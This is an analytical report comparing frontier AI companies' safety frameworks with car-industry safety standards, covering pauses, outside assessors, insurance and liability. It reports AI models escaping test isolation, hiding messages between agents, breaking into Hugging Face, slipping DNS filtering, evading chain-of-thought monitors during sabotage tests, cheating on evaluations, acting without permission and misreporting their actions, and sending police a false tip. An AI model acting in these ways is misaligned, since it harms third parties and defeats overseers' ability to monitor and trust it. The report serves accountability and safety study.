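The biggest difference is that the standards define risk by how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, while a capability threshold describes only what a model can do. Suppose a company gives a model with dangerous biological knowledge to 50 vetted scientists, and later to 100 million people. The model is over the threshold both times, but the risk is much higher the second time. Under the frameworks, companies do consider such factors when choosing safeguards, but Ziosi and colleagues found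 that the frameworks often don't explain how a test result translates into severity and likelihood, or why a company set a threshold where it did.

The standards also require companies to search systematically for risks, including new ones. Most of the frameworks start with a list of risks, so a company can miss a danger that isn't on it. The standards require companies to separate the managers who handle risk from the people who oversee them, and to provide enough staff and money for the work. Most of the frameworks name someone responsible but include little or nothing about staff or money.

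The frameworks are better than the standards in other ways. They list specific dangers and set out what should happen when a model reaches them, while the standards are often too abstract for an engineer to know what to test. Some frameworks provide for outside experts to try to defeat the safeguards, which general risk standards rarely mention. The frameworks also change faster. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and a standard written five years ago would predate ChatGPT. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two, using the standards for structure and the frameworks for content.

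Google DeepMind's framework, reorganised in April 2026, now follows much the same steps as a risk standard. Under it, the company identifies risks, judges them before and after safeguards, and decides whether to accept what remains. OpenAI lists ISO/IEC 42001 and guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology among the influences on its governance framework. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, so a certificate for it is little evidence that a particular model is safe.

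ISO still does not seem to have published a standard for severe risks from frontier models. Current law already provides for one. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use international standards, and the EU's Code is meant to serve until a European standard replaces it.

For now, companies are still writing the next rules themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no company should continue a frontier training run without structured safety documents if the run uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally these documents would be safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI treats that as a distant goal because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It has published only initial guidelines.

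## What the frameworks have changed inside AI companies so far

In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns. Only part of this followed from its safety framework, and OpenAI's own leaders made the decisions. Even so, nobody can point to an equally clear case of a carmaker stopping a product because of ISO 26262. Outside assessors now see much more of AI companies' work than they did a year ago, though they can't stop a release. There is no good evidence yet on whether any of these changes have reduced harm.

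Most of the record comes from one company, OpenAI, over a few months, so it may not be typical of the industry. It also mixes steps the framework required with steps OpenAI chose to take.

| OpenAI's decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Did its 2025 framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting work on Astra, August | Possible Critical hacking ability | Yes |
| Two-week pause in some training, August | Astra, and a model's break-in at another company | Partly |
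| Postponing its largest planned training run, August | The same two events | Apparently not |
| Pausing its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet during training | Not because of a new threshold |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | Not because of a new threshold |

### Astra at the highest threshold

Companies had already added safeguards at lower thresholds. Anthropic first applied its stricter protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule it out. OpenAI faced much the same uncertainty about Astra in August 2026, but at a level where its framework required more protection.

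A month earlier, one of OpenAI's unreleased research models had escaped from a test of its hacking ability. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model could reach an internal service that supplied software components, and it left files there as messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. It also used the service to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not find out about the break-in until a week later.

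OpenAI had two reasons to slow down, and only one came from its framework, which requires safeguards during development for Critical models. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. This pause was close to what the framework required.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to Gonzales's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). It put its largest planned run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The planned run had not yet produced a model whose abilities could be compared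 with a threshold, so this second delay looks voluntary.

OpenAI's explanations don't show how much each cause mattered. On 18 August, according to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the break-in had made them more urgent. Two weeks later a spokesperson said that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". Any company whose model had broken into another company's computers would probably have tightened its security, with or without a framework. But the framework had already committed OpenAI to act at the Critical level, which made it harder for anyone inside the company to argue for carrying on as before.

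OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after concluding that it had reached the Critical level. The threshold contributed to a delay of some weeks and to several changes in how OpenAI works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies, and an alignment test that the model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever customers let it use tools, which it says takes a lot of computing power. Like a second processor core in a brake controller, this monitoring costs money every time someone uses the product, so it is better evidence of a real change than a new document would be.

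The monitoring may not work as well as OpenAI would like. It relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall and stresses that most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee.

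This may be a case of means-ends decoupling. A company can install every safeguard its framework calls for and still depend on one that weakens with each new model. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the unfavourable results, but its leadership also decided that the safeguards were good enough.

### The September pause

On 20 September an agent was working on a training task that involved searching for information. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI did not stop the job until 2.5 hours later. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch failed.

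OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company disclosed in the same period that agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation.

The framework may have required this pause too. If the research model was as capable at hacking as Astra, it needed adequate safeguards during development, and one of its safeguards had just failed. But OpenAI linked the pause to the incidents and did not announce that another model had crossed a threshold. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the timing to the company's own judgment.

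The pause lasted eleven days, but some of the changes in OpenAI's research systems should last longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes training frontier models without live internet access. It also describes a safety review of each model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company also built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program.

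OpenAI has changed its designs, judging by the first of the four tests. The framework is harder to credit, because the largest changes followed break-ins and escapes that the existing rules had not prevented. Uber also reorganised its safety work after one of its test cars killed someone. If the framework had worked as intended, OpenAI would have isolated its test machines properly before July.

### The model OpenAI decided not to release

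OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, over safety concerns, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal. The company's researchers had found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

Suppose a programmer asks such a model why a website is slow. The model identifies an old database as the cause and deletes it without permission, then reports that it only read the log files. A company that gives the model access to its computers could lose data and not find out why.

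Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI dropped it and worked on making later models safer. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This is the clearest public case of an AI company refusing to release a new model over safety. The framework calls for safeguards against models that act against the company's wishes, so it may have covered the tests. But OpenAI did not base the decision on a capability threshold, and Jain referred to the company's own standards for safety and alignment.

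The case is also weaker evidence of restraint than it appears, because OpenAI had commercial reasons not to sell a model that ignores its instructions and lies about it. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens is better evidence, since few customers would pay extra for one and some researchers find it a nuisance. The delay to the first Astra is also better evidence, because many customers would have liked a model with its abilities sooner.

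Publicity makes the comparison with cars less reliable, since a carmaker may keep a similar decision quiet. OpenAI described its August pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development". The public was worried about AI at the time, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. That doesn't mean Anthropic had done less than OpenAI, but outsiders have less to examine when a company never pauses.

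### Late reports, rushed tests and missing disclosures

The companies have also had smaller failures, including the late and weak tests that Anthropic found in its own 2024 review. In 2025 Google let people use Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three weeks before publishing its model card, which describes the model and its safety tests. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised an updated version within three months, but took about six.

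A test can also happen on schedule but be too short. In April 2025 METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. It thought the model would have performed better if more effort had gone into the testing. It also found that o3 tended to cheat on tests to raise its score. METR added that testing a model before release is not enough on its own to manage risk. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

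More recently, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI failed to disclose that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page, and the incident came to light in early September 2026. Under the disclosure policy OpenAI has since described, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident. If staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that also advises on releases, decides. Employees therefore have a formal way to raise such a case, but the company still decides which incidents to publish.

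None of these failures caused a known catastrophe, and some were trivial. But they are direct evidence of policy-practice decoupling, and they occurred at companies that had strong reasons to look careful. Many involved a deadline. Safety work can delay a product launch, and until January 2026 no American law penalised a company for failing to follow its own framework.

The record is also less complete on weak tests than on late documents. Outsiders can tell when a document is late because they know when the model came out, but they learn of a weak test only if the company, or someone it gives access to, reports it. Anthropic therefore looks worse on testing than companies that have never published a similar review, though there is no reason to think the others did better.

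### What outside assessors can see and publish

Until recently, outside testers mostly received a finished or nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that this is too late. Its article *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in in July, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo has an interest in more access for evaluators, but the break-in supports its argument.

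In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations.

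| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad access, similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Redactions, and restrictions on using what employees say |
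| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions, and nothing about models that only staff can use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. The terms for one assessor, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, show how these limits could affect a report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. OpenAI approves the project's staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, but it may not publish results about at least one model it will see that is otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff.

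If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests for deception work well on a released model but miss most of the deception in an internal one, the public report could include only the first result. The full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. This restriction covers models like the one involved in the July break-in, which OpenAI had no plans to release.

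Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Under another condition, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so.

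Critics told NPR that these arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

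### Who pays, and who can say no

Transluce is not taking money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for the computing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR can afford this because it recently raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thought its work looked much like a contract for OpenAI, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused.

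These payment terms remove one of the problems that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat but leave another, because the AI company still chooses its assessors. The company also controls access to what they need to measure, which the Gujarat auditors could take for granted. Even an unpaid assessor could soften a report in order to be invited back. Transluce, for example, hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027, with terms still to be agreed. There is no sign that Transluce or anyone else has softened a report, and organisations whose donors value their independence would lose a lot if they were caught.

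Earlier work shows that such reviews can still be useful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of a report by Anthropic. For it, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies and included tests of their most capable internal models, but each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. In November 2026, METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led some people to call for new regulation, so the company's cooperation has not kept METR from publishing uncomfortable findings.

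These assessors are more independent than ISO 26262 requires, even at ASIL D. However, their formal role is smaller than a car assessor's. Apollo and Transluce will publish conclusions, but a launch doesn't require their approval.

At OpenAI, company leadership has the power to refuse, as does the Safety and Security Committee above it. Transluce can take a dispute directly to that committee, so an outsider has at least one way to reach someone who could act. It is unclear how actively the committee uses its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's duties as a charity and is not neutral, argues that early warning signs suggest the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight of safety decisions that state attorneys general secured when OpenAI restructured. The nonprofit could answer this criticism by publishing how it handled the pauses.

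Judged by the third test, AI companies have reviewers who can publicly report problems, but no outside reviewer can yet stop a model by refusing to approve it.

### What certificates and scorecards measure

Some AI companies also hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The standard requires policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. An outside certifier checks that the organisation has such a management system and uses it.

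The certificate is closer to the one for Hyundai Mobis's development process than to an assessment of a brake. The standard has no threshold for help with biological weapons, and its auditors don't test what a model can do. They can look for a record of the company's own tests, but they can't tell from it whether those tests were strong enough. The company also defines the scope of its certificate, so a buyer needs to check whether it covers the research systems, where the July and September incidents both began, as well as the commercial service.

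Scorecards are broader, but most of their evidence still comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks outside experts to grade companies on their safety practices. In its July 2025 scorecard, Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, and OpenAI got the next best, a C. The experts used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The institute published those answers in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

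The questionnaire asked, for example, whether the company had commissioned outside tests before release. OpenAI answered yes for o3, listed METR among the testers, and explained that testers had received early versions of the model as well as candidates for the final release. The answer was accurate, but a grader who had only the questionnaire would not have known that METR said it had too little time to test o3 properly.

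Stanford University's transparency index measures only how much companies disclose. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI no point for explaining how it acquires training data. The company had written only that the data included public information, material from partners and information from users and trainers. OpenAI could earn that point by publishing a fuller description without changing how it collects data. A company could also lose points for careful work that it doesn't disclose.

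Grades for documents are useful for judging the documents themselves, and they can put pressure on a company that has published nothing. They are weaker as evidence of conduct because a company can improve a document much more easily than its practice, which is the problem Meyer and Rowan described. Graders could learn more by checking a few promises against records, such as those showing when a test was run, which version of the model was tested, and when managers saw the result, but they would need the kind of access METR has at Anthropic.

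### Why a quiet record proves little

The frameworks are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes, and no AI model is known to have caused one on the scale they describe. This is almost no evidence that the frameworks work, because such a record is likely with or without them. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 5 per cent a year without frameworks, and that frameworks halve it. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is then about 86 per cent without frameworks and 93 per cent with them.

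Waiting longer doesn't help much, because it would take about 58 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 5 per cent a year. That calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but companies release more capable models every few months. The absence of a catastrophe in 2024 is poor evidence about the safety of a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself.

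Near misses are more frequent, so they should be more informative. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed security incidents involving their models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Meta's model hacked into another organisation's system during a test, after an outside testing company had set up the model's internet access wrongly. OpenAI's break-in also happened during a test. Frameworks depend on tests for dangerous abilities, and a badly isolated test can itself do harm, whereas an engineer who deliberately cuts a sensor wire on a test track knows where the car is.

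Counting near misses can also mislead. A company that starts monitoring all of its models will find incidents it would previously have missed, so its record will look worse as its safety improves. American recall figures have a similar flaw. The time a company takes to notice an incident may be a more useful measure. OpenAI took a week to learn of the break-in at Hugging Face and 15 minutes to detect the September escape. Two incidents of different kinds are not enough to establish a trend, but detection times could show improvement before anything terrible happens.

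It would have to cover every incident of a defined kind, including those that embarrass the company. California requires reports only of serious incidents, which may leave out many near misses. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA under common rules, so the agency can investigate patterns in them. For most AI near misses, the company whose model misbehaved still decides whether outsiders learn of them.

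## Which causes of the car industry's result exist in AI

Customers who could refuse a supplier's work probably did most to spread ISO 26262, and the AI industry has few such customers. Legal pressure on AI companies is growing, but most of it concerns harms that their safety frameworks don't cover. The companies have no settled technical method, and they replace their products much faster than carmakers do. But they share an interest in common rules, and in 2026 some asked governments to impose more.

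### No carmaker above the AI company

A carmaker could make a brake supplier follow ISO 26262 because it bought the brakes, was responsible for the finished car and could order from someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the carmaker's position, because they design, train and test their own models and often sell them directly to the public. The evidence from cars is weakest for companies in that position, because no larger company wrote the standard into carmakers' contracts either.

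Businesses that build products on a model look more like carmakers. Suppose a bank buys access to a model for its customer service assistant. The bank is responsible for what the assistant tells people, but it can't inspect the model and can buy from only a handful of companies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, finds that even large buyers routinely accept terms from AI companies that they would refuse from any other supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A bank that pays $2 million a year could recover at most $2 million, even if a mistake by the model cost it $50 million. The main exception is copyright, where the big AI companies protect their customers from claims.

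More bargaining power might not help, because the bank cares about other things, such as whether the assistant quotes the right balance and keeps accounts private. If a stranger used the same model to make a pathogen, the victims would probably have no connection with the bank. By contrast, a carmaker demanded ASIL D work on a throttle because a faulty one would injure people in its own cars. Some of the riskiest models also have no customers, such as the research model that broke into Hugging Face in July.

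There seems to be no public example of a business buyer requiring an AI company to follow its own safety framework, though confidential contracts may contain such clauses. Cloud platforms could demand more because many businesses reach AI models through them, but Microsoft and Google also develop their own models and would have to meet any strict demand themselves.

The American government has more power over AI companies than any other buyer, but it has used that power mainly as a regulator. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the authorities only months after the event. The White House then ordered AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately. Kahn considers this the closest the Trump administration had come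 to requiring anything of them. The order covers only the disclosure of incidents, so a company could obey it and still ignore its own safety framework.

AI companies could, however, treat their suppliers as carmakers treat theirs. Meta, for example, could respond to the hack that followed a contractor's faulty test setup by requiring a check of the test environment in its next contract. This would spread good practice to contractors, but nobody would check Meta itself.

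### Insurers are mostly withdrawing

Insurers might enforce AI safety frameworks in place of customers. In the United States, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its codes still shape building law. A building owner who ignores the fire code can't get insurance, and without insurance may not get a loan or a tenant. An insurer could refuse to cover an AI company that doesn't follow its own safety framework.

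Many insurers would rather not cover AI. CSIS counts more than 60 American property and casualty insurers that filed in 2026 to exclude it from future policies, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests. Insurers can't see which models their customers use or how carefully those customers use them. They also fear that one defect in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day, in which case their usual method of spreading risk would fail.

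AI companies can't buy enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage for AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can pay (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

A few specialist insurers do set conditions. Underwriters at Beazley ask how a customer governs its use of AI, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers up to $50 million per customer. But these insurers deal mostly with businesses that use AI. An insurer that asks who supervises a retailer's chatbot doesn't learn whether the company that built the model ran its tests for dangerous abilities.

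Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, proposes that AI companies form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would want inspectors inside its rivals. Nuclear power companies already have such an insurer. Trout works for AIUC and has a financial interest in AI insurance, but the proposal addresses the lack of an AI equivalent to the carmaker, which can require its suppliers to follow ISO 26262. A mutual could put similar pressure on a careless member by raising its premium or refusing to renew its cover. AI companies are more likely to use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive would not be independent of the company whose risks it priced.

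### What people in Europe will be able to claim

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have to write it into national law, but by August only three of the 27 had finished and twelve had drafts, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Some will probably miss the deadline.

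The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product. Under it, no contract can limit what a company owes an injured person, so a clause capping liability at 12 months' fees has no effect on such a claim. If an AI model is a defective component of someone else's product, the model's developer can be liable along with the product's manufacturer.

The directive covers only certain victims and losses. Suppose an AI agent wipes a shared computer and destroys a family's photographs along with the customer records of the parents' shop. The family can claim for the photographs but not for the records, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive after the July break-in, because only individuals can claim. A company can also avoid liability by proving that it never put the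 product on the market or into service, so the directive may not cover models that stay in the laboratory.

Deliberate misuse does not automatically excuse a company, because its liability does not shrink when someone else's act also contributed to the harm. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital's computers, an injured patient could argue that the model was defective because its safeguards were too easy to get around. The patient would still have to show a defect and a causal link, though a court could presume either one in a technically complex case.

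AI companies may get more protection than carmakers from the defence that nobody could have detected the defect at the time. Car engineers have decades of published research on how throttles fail, whereas an AI company could argue that no known test would have exposed what its model did. Finland excludes this defence, but Germany keeps it.

The directive therefore adds some pressure, but probably less than its wording suggests. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, argues that it keeps the limits that made the 1985 version largely ineffective. A separate directive on AI liability would have gone further, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 the European Parliament's centrist parties disagreed over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

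### American lawsuits and the standard of care

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that the break-in at Hugging Face has led to inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warn investigators against calling the agents "rogue", because the word draws attention to the model's behaviour and away from the managers who decided how to build and test it. A carmaker would have trouble avoiding responsibility for a faulty throttle by describing it that way.

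Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the incident in September. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and is not seeking money, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

It is unclear whether existing law covers such cases. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish if an agent acted without instructions. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and leave nobody liable (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Even so, the Trump administration prefers to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules.

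Most of the lawsuits that have already lost AI companies money or hurt their reputations are about issues such as copyright and what chatbots say to vulnerable people. These cases may make companies more careful in general, but a copyright settlement doesn't give them a reason to test a model for help with pathogens.

Liability also deters a company less when the harm it could cause exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. The company would lose money by spending $5 billion on a safeguard that removes the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion in expected harm. Carmakers seldom face this problem, because they can usually pay for even a large recall or a series of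 fatal crashes.

If a case does reach a jury, a published framework could help define the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful company would have done. No court seems to have ruled on this yet. Lawyers could use a framework against the company that wrote it, by showing that the company broke its own promise, or against a rival. For example, if ten of twelve companies promise to test models before staff use them, the other two will have trouble calling the precaution unreasonable.

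If a safety framework can be used against the company that wrote it, the company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. This is less of a problem with ISO 26262, because no carmaker can rewrite the standard alone.

Two proposals in Congress would give safety frameworks very different legal weight. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A company could then cite its framework, and the industry's, as evidence of what is reasonable. The other, Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill, would impose strict liability, holding developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, a complete safety file would not be a defence, so a company would gain from its framework only if following it prevented harm. Kahn notes some disadvantages, including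 the possible effect on developers who release their models openly.

### Methods and models that keep changing

ISO 26262 mostly organised methods that engineers already trusted, but AI companies are writing safety rules while still inventing the tests those rules depend on.

Nobody can list everything a general model will do. In 2023, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed that AI risk assessments borrow the self-driving car industry's "operational design domain", a description of the conditions a system is meant to work in. A team can write one for a model that sorts insurance claims, but it is much harder to write one for a model that answers questions about insurance, chemistry and computer security for millions of people. Without one, an engineer can't do the equivalent of rating exposure.

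Outsiders have even less information. According to CSIS, the insurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers cannot judge frontier models at all, because access to the newest models is restricted and benchmarks are now too easy. Ziosi and colleagues write that there is little guidance on how to divide responsibility for risk when one company both develops a model and sells it to users.

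Frequent releases make this worse. Carmakers sell a design for years, so the evidence behind it stays useful. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI will take four months, and an assessor who needed that long to examine one model would report after its successor was on sale. Assessors can avoid this by examining things that outlast a model, such as the monitoring system or the rules for isolating tests. But that work is closer to an audit than an assessment, and a monitor that worked on one model can fail on the next.

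Short cycles have one advantage for safety, which is that an AI company can change a model for all its users within hours, while a carmaker may need months to get recalled cars into workshops. AI companies can also choose to slow down. Anthropic has delayed training its next model, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026), and OpenAI paused training twice earlier in the year. Routine delays would give assessors more time, but for now each company decides when to stop and resume.

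### Why some AI companies ask for rules

Car suppliers told NHTSA that it was too early to make ISO 26262 compulsory, but some AI companies have asked for legal requirements. OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the state's AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Anthropic asked for mandatory checks in November, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability scheme for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

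Carmakers could spread a common standard through their contracts with suppliers, so they didn't need a law. AI companies have no equivalent customers to impose a standard and no contracts with their rivals, so only a government can make them all bear the same costs. Each company could also be harmed by a rival's accident. Trout compares this danger to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the whole nuclear industry. Every AI company would benefit from research that helped its rivals prevent such an accident, but each would prefer that someone else paid for it.

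OpenAI's request may have been self-interested. It came a month after OpenAI's own model had broken into another company, when OpenAI had good reason to look responsible. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones. Even if companies want rules, agreeing on them will be much harder, since their frameworks define even the danger from biological weapons differently.

### Will frameworks become practice, or ritual?

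Ziosi and colleagues are optimistic about in-house methods, which they regard as normal in a new field and want to develop into shared standards. ISO 26262 also grew out of companies' private methods. In Europe, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published by DG CNECT, the European Commission's technology department, already adds detail to one commitment in the Code by turning it into a checklist. The report draws on best practice in other safety-critical industries and separates the people who own a risk from those who oversee them, those who support and monitor the work, and those who provide assurance that it is sound.

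The best reply is that a company can satisfy a checklist of responsibilities with an organisation chart. Car safety methods spread because suppliers lost orders without them, and the closest equivalent in AI is the European Commission's power to fine companies. That power is new, but the Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents, so the optimists' view may soon be tested. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework is evidence against that view, because it loosened a commitment after more than two years of experience.

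People who expect ritual can point to cyber insurance. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose research CSIS summarises, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding good security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Trout, although more hopeful about insurers, reports that after some breaches they provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduced the company's risk of losing a lawsuit, but it also made another breach more likely.

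But some AI safeguards require more of a company than ritual is supposed to. OpenAI uses a lot of computing power to monitor Astra, and it gave up a planned release in October. Cyber insurance has also improved, though it took more than twenty years. According to Trout, insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require some basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login.

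A third group doubts that ordinary safety rules suit AI at all. Keith Porcaro argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, so the law should treat it like other ultrahazardous activities. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants compulsory liability insurance modelled on that for nuclear power. Their proposals imply that cars are the wrong comparison. The dangers are new, and some come from people trying to cause harm. An attacker who fails to get past a classifier can try many other wordings, whereas a hazard such as a slippery road doesn't adapt to a car's safety features. There are also no failure rates from which to calculate a risk.

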